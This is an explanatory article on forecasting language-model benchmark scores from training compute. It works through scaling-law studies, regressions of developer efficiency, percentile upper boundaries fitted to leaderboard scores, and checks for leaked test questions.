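Guessing makes early progress hard to detect on multiple-choice benchmarks. If a model knows 2% of the answers on a test with four options per question and guesses the rest, its expected score is 26.5%, compared with 25% for a model that guesses every answer. With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.4 points, so a developer can hardly tell the two models apart.

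Benchmark scores are also hard to predict from loss on the right answer because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A multiple-choice question is usually counted as correct if the model gives the right option a higher probability than any other listed option. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.01 and the best wrong option 0.005, while a larger model gives them 0.10 and 0.12. The larger model has half the loss on the right answer, 2.3 instead of 4.6, but only the small model gets the question right.

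In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters, using five model families and a dozen benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the models' results. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the probability of the right answer. That fell to about 40% of questions when they divided this probability by the total for the listed options, and fell again when they converted the resulting shares into right and wrong marks.

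They also found that as compute grows, models tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, by amounts that vary widely from question to question. These changes don't cancel out across a benchmark, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them was close to being the model's top choice. Using the Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit for probability placed on the right answer, didn't help either. The 2023 paper had used the same measure to make jumps disappear, so a curve without jumps can evidently still be hard to predict.

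### How often the curves fit at all

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined each of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' results. On 18 tasks (39%), scores improved smoothly and lay close to a straight line after they transformed the loss. The other 28 did not follow this pattern. On some, larger models did worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, scores rose and then fell, fell and then rose, improved too noisily to be useful, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

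A good fit in one set-up may not hold in another. The team compared results on ten of these tasks with those from a second project that had used some of the same training text. On Commonsense QA, scores in the first project changed direction as loss fell, while scores in the second followed a clean curve. The projects differed in model design and in the number of answer options. Comparisons between models also depended on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on RedPajama looked better than models trained on the C4 dataset when the team measured loss on C4, but worse when it measured loss on computer code.

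The figure of 39% can be consistent with the success of Gadre and of Krajewski because the studies measured different things. Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over 17 of the 46 tasks, chosen because a model with 154 million parameters already scored at least ten points above chance on them. Krajewski's team at Apple chose twelve popular benchmarks and dropped the runs near the floor. Lourie and colleagues kept every task and counted the flat-then-steep ones as failures because a straight line does not fit them, although an S-curve might. At this scale, a simple curve did not fit most tasks in a broad collection, but the better-behaved ones were predictable.

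Some of the failures may also come from poorly tuned small runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law for loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so a developer that tunes lightly gets noisy results at the sizes it uses for the fit. The paper concerns loss rather than benchmark scores, and Lourie and colleagues still warn that extrapolation magnifies small errors.

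A more flexible curve also improves predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the score histories of public models. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves fitted to loss.

### When every small model fails

The hardest case for all these methods is a benchmark on which every model that developers have the compute to test scores close to zero. Developers can let the model try each problem many times and count the rare successes, but that soon takes too much compute. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less compute and works by making the test easier by a controlled amount. The researchers show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and vary the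 size of the hint. Scores rise smoothly with the hint even for weak models. The researchers then fit one S-shaped surface to the scores as a function of compute and hint size, and use it to predict how a large model would score with no hint.

One test of the new method used the Delphi models and GSM8K. The largest model, trained with 10^23 FLOP, scored 25.9%. The method predicted this score to within 3 points from models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute, nearly all of which scored 0.5 to 2%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, including competition mathematics and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, using hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

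The method needs a correct worked solution for each problem. The GSM8K result also required a suitable stronger model and several runs at each budget, averaged together, that differed in their random starting point. When the team used only the original run at each budget, the average error on GSM8K grew from 3.3 points to 10.2.

A developer with a well-tuned series of its own runs can therefore expect to forecast its next model's loss to within about 1%, and its average score on established benchmarks to within a couple of points. It can do nearly as well on many single benchmarks if its smaller models already score clearly above guessing and the next model uses at most about ten times their compute. Beyond that, it should check each benchmark separately and expect some scores to depart from the forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier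 work of this kind had not tested its curves on demanding reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Forecasts that use hints have begun to cover hard problems, but only where someone has written a test and its solutions.

Most of these forecasts also describe a model before post-training. An outsider doesn't have the small runs, rarely has a comparable loss figure, and usually sees the model only after post-training. Zhang and colleagues note that post-training can change a model's scores substantially without adding pre-training compute.

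## The average score of many developers' models at a given compute

An outsider cannot repeat a developer's experiments, but can compare the scores of other developers' models with the compute used to train them. The outsider needs a list of models with scores on one benchmark, preferably from a leaderboard that tested them all in the same way, and an estimate of each model's training compute. The outsider corrects the scores for guessing, converts them to log-odds and fits a line against the logarithm of compute. Converting the line back to percentages gives a curve of the average score at each level of compute.

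In a 2023 Epoch AI study, David Owen tested how far ahead such a curve can predict. He used scores on BIG-Bench and on MMLU, an older and easier exam than MMLU-Pro. He estimated each model's loss from its parameters and tokens with a scaling law, then plotted scores against the compute needed to reach that loss with the best split between parameters and tokens, rather than against raw compute. This keeps a developer that deliberately trained a small, cheap model from looking inefficient.

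Owen then hid the models with the most compute, fitted an S-curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden scores. Across a tenfold increase in compute, the predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points, and the error grew with larger increases. The method needs some models that have already begun to improve, because the scores of very weak models give little indication of a steep rise to come. Predictions for single tasks were less reliable. More than half had errors below 10%, but a few were far off, especially on multiple-choice tasks.

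A six-point error is tolerable when forecasting roughly how capable a much larger model will be, but it is a bigger problem when judging whether one model is efficient. Near a score of 50%, at the slope Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, doubling the compute adds only about six points.

### Within a family and across families

Owen's curve treats every developer's models alike. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, examined what that costs. They collected the scores of 77 pre-trained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and looked for the weighted averages that best separate strong models from weak ones. A single average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. They then compared this measure of general capability, S, with training compute, C, and found that within each family f the relationship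 was close to a straight line:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

Compute explained more than 90% of the differences between models of the same family. A developer keeps the training text, architecture and methods nearly the same within a family, so compute is almost the only thing that varies. Between families, the text, architecture and methods also vary, and the line has a different slope, θ, and height, ν.

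Pooling families can also give the wrong slope. Take four invented models from two families:

| Family | Compute (FLOP) | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10^22 | 17% | −1.6 |
| Older | 10^23 | 31% | −0.8 |
| Newer | 10^24 | 69% | 0.8 |
| Newer | 10^25 | 83% | 1.6 |

In both families, ten times the compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds. The older recipe would have reached only 50% at 10^24 FLOP, so the newer recipe has the same effect as ten times the compute. A line fitted to all four points has a steeper slope of 1.12 and passes close to both newer models, so someone relying on it would credit nearly all of their advantage to compute. Real data have the same pattern, since newer models tend to have both better recipes and more compute.

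Ruan and colleagues also compared how well compute and their capability measure predict scores. They took four BIG-Bench tasks that other researchers had called emergent, fitted curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. Predictions from compute had much larger errors than those from the capability measure. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well. The capability measure is little help to someone who knows only a model's compute, because it is calculated from the finished model's scores on other benchmarks.

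A compromise is to give all families the same slope but let each have its own height. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) does this for a few underlying skills instead of for each benchmark. The height accounts for differences between families, such as the quality of their data or post-training, and a single small model from a family is enough to estimate it. In tests on 12 benchmarks, the method predicted larger models' scores about as well as the alternatives or better. On some benchmarks, using one height for all families worked almost as well.

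In their results, reasoning scores depended mostly on the number of parameters and only slightly on training tokens, so two models with the same compute can have different expected scores. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that patterns specific to skills, benchmarks and model families describe the data better than one overall law.

### Separating compute from date and developer

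Mertens and colleagues built the fullest version of the average curve, to find out whether leading companies have methods that others lack. Their 809 models appeared between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the MMLU-Pro scores come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The team looked up the numbers of training tokens in model descriptions and papers. It then fitted this equation:

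log-odds of score = constant + slope × log10(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term captures progress that all developers share. It has one value for each of three periods: up to September 2023, from then until June 2024, and from July 2024 on. The developer term captures how much more a company gets from its compute than others do. Ten major developers have their own terms, and the rest fall into three groups by the average compute of their models. The model term is the residual that the other terms leave unexplained.

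Llama 3.1 405B can serve as an example. Meta released it in July 2024 and used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, whose base-10 logarithm is 25.58. The fitted constant is −21.10, the slope 0.789, the last period's term 0.692 and Meta's term 0.535, so the expected log-odds are

−21.10 + 0.789 × 25.58 + 0.692 + 0.535 ≈ 0.31

That is an expected score of 58% after the correction for guessing, or 62% on the actual test. The model scored 73.3% in DeepSeek's tests, which gives a residual of 0.55 and a compute factor of 5. These figures compare the model with what Meta usually gets from its compute. Without Meta's term, the comparison is with a small developer, whose expected score would be 50%, and the factor rises to 24. A model's compute factor can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the average curve includes its developer's usual advantage.

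Compute, period and developer are correlated, because later models tend to use more compute and large companies train most of the biggest ones. To separate their contributions, the team added them to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much each improved the fit, a method called Shapley decomposition. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in log-odds and individual model differences explained 47%, which leaves 21% for period and developer together. Among the 122 models from the ten major developers, compute explained 45% and model differences 36%. Depending on which models the team included, developers accounted for 14 to 34% of the variation and shared progress for 3 to 10%.

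Shared progress was large, but it explains little of the variation because the models differ far more in compute. The period term implies that a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times the compute to match a similar model in the last period. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th.

The estimates also don't show the 7.5-fold gain arriving steadily. The middle period's term is 0.702, slightly higher than the last period's 0.692, so the regression places all of the shared progress before mid-2024. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for some later progress, but converting the gain into a yearly rate would still assume that progress was steady.

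### How much of the frontier is compute

The paper's best-known result is that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. To get it, Mertens and colleagues broke down the scores of the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute's share rose from 77% to 88%. The gap between the two scores is 2.5 in log-odds, which the regression divides as follows:

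| Source of the change | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. The last row is negative because GPT-4.5 was much less compute-efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

This depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 took, which OpenAI has not published. The team relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and its figure for GPT-4.5 works out at 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, at most a seventh of the team's figure. If the slope stays the same, compute then contributes 1.7 to 2.2 instead of 2.9, and at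 least half of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears. Compute is still the largest contribution, but it no longer exceeds the total.

Because these estimates were unreliable, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depended on them. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute again makes the largest contribution, at 1.5. But the four published parts of this breakdown add up to 1.2, while the two models' scores differ by 1.8 in log-odds, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

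Efficiency matters more below the frontier. The team set a low threshold, a score of 15% after the correction for guessing, and looked for the model that reached it with the least compute. In early 2023 that was Google's Flan-UL2, with about 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the study period it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftyfold reduction. In the regression, shared progress and differences between the two companies each account for about half of that reduction. When the team included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

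### From log-odds to a compute factor

A developer's term converts to a compute factor in the same way as a residual. With δ for the term and β for the slope, the factor M is

M = 10^(δ/β)

DeepSeek's term is 0.282. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10^0.357 is about 2.3, so a small developer would have needed about 2.3 times as much compute to match DeepSeek's results. The term's standard error is 0.224, so a range of about two standard errors either way runs from −0.16 to 0.72, which corresponds to a compute factor between 0.6 and 8. DeepSeek could have been less efficient than a typical small developer or several times more efficient.

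The table applies the same calculation to all ten companies, with the slope held at 0.789.

| Developer | Term in log-odds | Compute factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 4.8 | 1.0 to 23 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6.2 | 2.0 to 19 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7.0 | 2.3 to 22 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 8.7 | 0.2 to 380 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
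| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 61 | 41 to 92 |

The ranges for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are too wide to be useful. These companies' models used far more compute than the reference models from small developers, so a small error in the slope builds up over several powers of ten of compute.

The estimates for Microsoft and Nvidia are less certain than their narrow ranges suggest. Mertens and colleagues calculated the standard errors by treating each developer's models as one group. That method cannot measure how much a company's term would change if the company had released a different handful of models.

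Microsoft and Nvidia may also owe part of their lead to compute that the regression leaves out. Microsoft's best-known open models, the Phi family, also stood out from the general pattern in Ruan and colleagues' data. Ruan's team thought this was probably because Microsoft had generated some of Phi's training text with other models, using compute that nobody had counted. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then training the result to imitate the original, so most of the compute behind Minitron went into training the original.

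DeepSeek's average, by contrast, is probably too low. Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation that includes its inactive parameters. Counting only the active ones makes V3's compute factor 18 times higher. How much this would raise the company's average depends on its other models in the data and on how the team calculated their compute.

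### The slope decides the answer

The slope is in the exponent of the conversion formula, so a modest change in it has a large effect on the compute factor. Mertens and colleagues also fitted their equation to the major developers' models alone, and then separately to the half of those models trained with less compute and the half trained with more. The slope was more than twice as steep for the lower-compute half.

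| Models in the regression | Slope | Compute factor for one unit of log-odds | Factor for scoring 60% where the curve gives 50% | DeepSeek's efficiency relative to Meta's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 19 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Major developers, all 122 | 0.885 | 13 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Major developers, 61 smaller | 1.096 | 8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Major developers, 61 larger | 0.467 | 140 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

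Raising a model's score by one unit of log-odds, such as from 50% to 73%, takes about 8 times the compute at the smaller models' slope and about 140 times at the larger models'. The same performance could therefore count as an eightfold or a 140-fold gain in efficiency, depending on the slope used.

The last column is DeepSeek's developer term minus Meta's in each regression, converted to relative efficiency. The results range from DeepSeek being half as efficient as Meta to more than seven times as efficient, even though they all use the same dataset and equation. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences, and its 61 models are spread over ten companies, leaving only a few for each. The four figures therefore shouldn't settle which company is more efficient.

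The slope for larger models might be lower because extra compute really does bring less at that scale, or because the scores are getting close to the benchmark's ceiling. It might also be an artefact of bad compute estimates. Random errors in compute spread the points sideways and flatten the fitted line. Suppose the larger models' true compute has a standard deviation of 0.6 powers of ten and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted slope would then be

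0.6² / (0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.59

times the true one, which would turn a slope of 0.79 into 0.47. The two standard deviations are invented, but errors of that size are quite possible when developers keep their numbers secret. A line that is too flat also exaggerates every compute factor calculated from it, so poor data on compute can make companies seem to differ more in efficiency than they do.

The team also checked whether the slope had changed over time. The estimates rise from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

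### A developer's own models differ too

Models differ a great deal even when they have the same developer, release period and training compute. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. That gap is about 1.3 in log-odds, so two models matched on all three could score 35% and 65% without either being unusual.

Mertens and colleagues attribute this spread within companies to experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning, as well as changes in a company's methods that a single developer term cannot capture. Errors in the compute estimates also add to the spread. A company's average is therefore of little use for predicting how its next model will score. Apart from Microsoft, Nvidia and 01.AI, the estimated differences between companies are smaller than the spread within them.

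The team repeated the analysis for 785 models on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. Shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Compute still explained about three quarters of the best models' performance. The team suggests that some developers had deliberately trained for mathematics. A company can do that at any level of compute, so the average curve is less reliable for subjects that developers have focused on.

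### Which models have a known compute

An average curve can only include models whose training compute somebody has published or can estimate, and these are not a representative sample. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only nine have a high-precision compute estimate, and none of them is from those three companies.

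Epoch AI plotted models' training compute against their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. But the plot has few points at high compute, and it leaves out some of the best models because the data lists no compute for GPT-4o or for the Claude and Gemini models. These include versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that scored 58%, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, whose compute Meta published.

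This can bias the curve as well as leaving fewer data points to fit it to. Suppose that equal numbers of open and closed models are trained with 10^25 FLOP, and that the typical open model scores 60% and the typical closed one 77%. The average score, calculated in log-odds, is 69%. A curve fitted only to the open models gives 60%, so an open model that scored 69% would appear to do as well as a typical model with 3.2 times its compute, even though it was average. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because a company that needed unusually little compute to train a model has a good reason to publish the figures.

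At the lower end, where data are plentiful, the sample is skewed differently. Mertens and colleagues' data include 770 models that are versions of just 211 base models, because people download open models, fine-tune them and submit the results to the leaderboard. A base model that many people adapted is counted many times, so the average gives more weight to popular base models. It also omits failed training runs, which developers seldom release.

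The data also exclude reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues dropped ten, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute that such models use while answering. Adding them back left the shares of variation unchanged but made progress at the frontier depend less on compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. On that estimate, a typical reasoning model would land 0.79 log-odds above the curve and appear ten times as efficient as expected, even if its developer used only techniques that its competitors also used. Since the data stop in March 2025, the curve is a poor baseline for the leading models of 2026, nearly all of which reason before they answer.

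Using benchmark scores to estimate the missing compute figures for frontier models would make the argument circular. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. One of the larger errors was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train but received an estimate of 4.6 × 10^24. The estimate was too high because DeepSeek got more out of its compute than the method assumes.

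## The highest score reached at a given compute

Models with the same training compute can score very differently. For example, Meta released Llama 3 70B as a base model and as a version tuned to follow instructions. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that, after correction for guessing, the base model scored 19.7% on the science benchmark GPQA and the tuned version scored 4.9%. An average curve combines results like these, while an upper boundary estimates the score that a given amount of compute can reach if development goes well.

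Zhang and colleagues fitted an upper boundary to the scores on each of six benchmarks. They used about 5,000 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and ran about 2,400 more open models through the leaderboard's tests. The added models date from April 2024 to March 2026 and include members of Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families. Each model is plotted at the pre-training compute of its base model, so fine-tuned versions of the same base model form a vertical column, however much compute their makers used for post-training.

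### Fitting a curve near the top

A curve drawn through the best score at each level of compute depends on how many models people have tried. Suppose models with the same compute score 50% on average, and their log-odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about the spread that Mertens and colleagues found within major developers. The best of 10 such models would typically score about 68%, the best of 100 about 78% and the best of 1,000 about 83%, even if nobody's methods improved. The score that 2% of models exceed would stay at 74% however many models people tried.

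A single odd model can also set the maximum. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Benchmaxx, a model built on Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B. It scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang's team did not investigate the cause, but notes that other people usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated high score may come from leaked test questions or from tuning a model to the test.

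They therefore used quantile regression, which fits a curve that a chosen share of the points should lie below. Ordinary regression penalises a curve equally for being too high or too low. Quantile regression uses unequal penalties, and for the 98th percentile they are

0.98 × (score − curve) for a model above the curve

0.02 × (curve − score) for a model below it

If 100 models used the same compute and five of them score above the curve, raising the curve by one point cuts the penalty for those five by 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 and adds 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 for the other 95. The total falls, so the curve should be higher. If only one model is above the curve, raising it by one point cuts the penalty by 0.98 but adds 1.98, so the curve is already too high. The decrease and increase are equal when two models are above the curve and 98 are below.

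The computer adds up these penalties over all the models and looks for the curve with the lowest total. Zhang and colleagues slightly rounded off the corner where the two penalties meet, which makes the search easier. They also required the curve to have an S-shape:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute and q(z) is the upper boundary. The floor is y₀ and the ceiling is y₀ + L, which cannot exceed 100%. The constants a and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. The team did not allow β to be negative, so the boundary cannot fall as compute grows.

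### What 10^24 FLOP can yield

The fitted boundaries at 10^24 FLOP, about a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, are as follows:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Upper boundary | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions, such as including a given word | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| BBH | 23 hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70.0% | varies by task |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% | 51.4% |
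| MATH Level 5 | The hardest school competition problems | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Long puzzles such as murder mysteries | 53.5% | varies by task |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | 23.2% |

The published figures must be raw scores, not scores corrected for guessing, because the highest corrected GPQA score in Hugging Face's results table is 29.4%. Guessing earns 25% on GPQA and about 10% on MMLU-Pro, but nothing on IFEval or MATH Level 5, where the model has to write its own answer. BBH and MuSR combine tasks with different numbers of options, and Hugging Face's staff explained in *Raw results to normalized results* that each task needs its own correction.

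The amount of post-training needed to get near these scores depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues compared the boundary with the scores of official base models, which had not been post-trained. The base models were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Some base models also scored lower than others trained with less compute, whereas the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute.

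### A model between the two baselines

The average curve and the upper boundary give very different figures for the same amount of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the regression by Mertens and colleagues gives this for a small developer in the last period of their data:

−21.10 + 0.789 × 24 + 0.692 ≈ −1.47

That is a score of 18.7%, which Mertens and colleagues corrected for guessing. The boundary's 56.3% is a raw score. The average converts to a raw score of 10% + 0.9 × 18.7% = 26.8%, so the gap is 30 points. Using the corrected score would exaggerate it to 38.

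Hugging Face corrects MMLU-Pro scores for guessing by assuming that guessing earns 10%. It earns slightly more because about 17% of the questions have only three to nine options, as ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*. Converting the corrected scores back to raw scores with the same 10% cancels this error.

Adding a company's own term to the regression fills in the space between the two baselines:

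| Baseline for MMLU-Pro at 10^24 FLOP | Corrected score | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Average, small developer | 19% | 27% |
| Average, Meta | 28% | 35% |
| Average, Alibaba | 31% | 38% |
| Average, Microsoft | 48% | 54% |
| Upper boundary | 51% | 56% |

Llama 2 70B, trained with 10^23.9 FLOP, scored between the small-developer average and the boundary, so whether it looks efficient depends on which one it is compared with. It scored 30.2% after correction, or 37% raw. The average curve for small developers gives 26% raw at that compute, even for the last period, which began about a year after Meta released the model. By that comparison, Llama 2 70B did as well as a typical small developer's model with eight times its compute. But it was about 19 points below the boundary, and closing that gap at the regression's slope would take more than ten times the compute.

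The studies roughly agree on the highest score. If models from one developer vary as much as Mertens and colleagues found, and their log-odds follow a bell curve, the top 2% should be about 1.0 in log-odds above the developer's average. Starting from Meta's average, that gives a raw score of 57%, close to the fitted boundary of 56%. Such a close match is partly luck, since the two teams used different sets of models. Still, it suggests that the 30-point gap comes mostly from the choice of comparison rather than from conflicting data.

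### Whether the boundary holds for later models

A developer can plan with the boundary only if it also holds for models released after it was fitted. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three covering the quarters through March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and measured the share of models from the next period that scored at or below it, using only levels of compute that both periods covered. The target share was 98%, and the coverage error is the difference between the actual share and that target.

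On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the coverage error stayed within two percentage points in every test, so at most 4% of the newer models exceeded a boundary that 2% should have exceeded. A boundary set much too high would also pass, because coverage cannot exceed 100%, which is only two points above the 98% target.

The S-curve described newer models better than a flat line that ignores compute. Averaged over all six benchmarks, its coverage error on those models was 2.2 points, against 3.6 for the flat line. Its average penalty, which also increases when a boundary is too high, was about 21% lower. A more flexible rising curve did no better than the S-curve on coverage and about equally well on the penalty, so the S-curve's four constants seem to be enough.

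The boundary failed on MATH Level 5, where more of the newer models exceeded it than it allowed for, most clearly in the first test. The same problem was milder on IFEval. Most of the misses were at medium to high compute.

The 2,400 models that the team tested itself gave a similar result. The boundary from the leaderboard remained above the best of them on nearly every benchmark, again with exceptions on MATH Level 5, where the new scores were higher mainly among models with the most compute. The boundaries held better than expected, since about 48 of the new models should have exceeded each one if they had come from the same population as the old models. This may be because people submit models to a leaderboard to rank highly, while the team picked many of its models because they were popular.

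### Small models and the rise in mathematics

To see how far small models have come, Zhang and colleagues fitted another 98th-percentile boundary, this time to the number of parameters and the release date instead of compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score changed as follows between the earliest and latest dates in the data:

| Benchmark | Earliest date | Latest date |
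|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Larger models still score notably higher on MMLU-Pro, but they have little left to gain on MATH Level 5, where small models have nearly reached the ceiling. If the logarithm in the team's formula is natural, doubling the parameters of a 13-billion-parameter model at the latest date would add about 8 points on MMLU-Pro but only 2 on MATH Level 5.

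The rise on MMLU-Pro is consistent with a stable boundary, because the boundary is stable for a fixed amount of compute, while the rise is for a fixed number of parameters. Developers have been training small models on more text, so a newer model of the same size was often trained with much more compute. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and training it on 18 trillion takes 1.4 × 10^24. The early figures are also doubtful, because the fit gives model size no effect on MMLU-Pro scores at the earliest date.

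More compute cannot explain all of the rise in mathematics scores, because the highest score reached at a given compute rose too. The 54% in the earlier table comes from leaderboard models released by March 2025, while the 94% also includes models from the following year. Anyone who still used 54% as the limit for 10^24 FLOP would mistake many ordinary recent models for exceptional ones.

Leaked test questions could produce the same pattern, and the team looked for signs of this in the AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. Its problems became public on 6 February 2025. No model released before then could have trained on them, but every model in the comparison came out after MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems. The team used the MATH-500 scores to predict the AIME scores:

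log-odds of AIME score = α + β × log-odds of MATH-500 score + γ × (1 if released after the AIME, otherwise 0)

If later models had memorised AIME answers, they should score higher on the AIME than their MATH-500 results would suggest, and γ would be positive. Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so a modest amount of leakage remains possible. The test also cannot distinguish leakage from a real improvement that helped more on the AIME than on MATH-500, or detect leakage that raised both scores together.

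There is little evidence for the leading closed models. Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to Epoch AI's smaller collection, which includes closed models whose compute is known or estimated. GPQA Diamond scores rose with compute, as in Epoch AI's plot, and the S-curve again did as well as a more flexible curve. Scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME did not rise with compute. An S-curve in compute is of little use for these two benchmarks, because there are so few models and post-training matters so much in mathematics.

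### Where the boundary is unreliable

Using the 98th percentile instead of the best model's score solves only part of the problem. The percentile does not rise just because more models of the same kind appear, but it does rise if developers try more versions before releasing one. In the earlier example, where models averaged 50%, the 98th percentile was 74%. If each developer trained ten versions and released only the best, the 98th percentile of the released models would be about 81%. A newcomer who could train only one version should not expect to reach that score with the same training compute.

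Leaderboards encourage this kind of search. Some top entries on Hugging Face's first leaderboard came from more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging (combining the parameters of several models). Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* warns that merged models tend to have scores that overstate their actual performance. Such entries can raise the boundary without showing that anyone could build a more capable model with that compute.

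The boundary is also poorly known where there are few models. In a group of 50, one model on average should exceed the true 98th percentile, and there is a 36% chance that none will. Zhang and colleagues count 633 entries in their data built on Llama 3 8B, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but only about 50 built on the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which took about 6 × 10^24. Their curve is therefore based on far more models near 10^24 FLOP than at higher compute, where it depends on one or two high scorers and the assumed S-shape. Even the 633 entries are weaker evidence than 633 independent models would be, because they all share one base model and whatever Meta got right or wrong in training it.

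Testing more models would reduce the uncertainty in the curve, but large ones are expensive to run. The team devised a way to pick the models that would reduce it most for their cost, while spreading the choice across levels of compute. This recovered nearly the same boundaries as testing every model, for about 20% of the cost, or 5% on GPQA and MuSR. The method cannot help at levels of compute where nobody has released a model.

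A boundary also applies only to scores obtained with the same test procedure. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU with an elaborate prompting method and 83.7% with the usual one, in which the model sees five worked examples. A company may report a score from a method that gives higher scores, so its figure could exceed a boundary fitted to leaderboard scores even if the model is no better.

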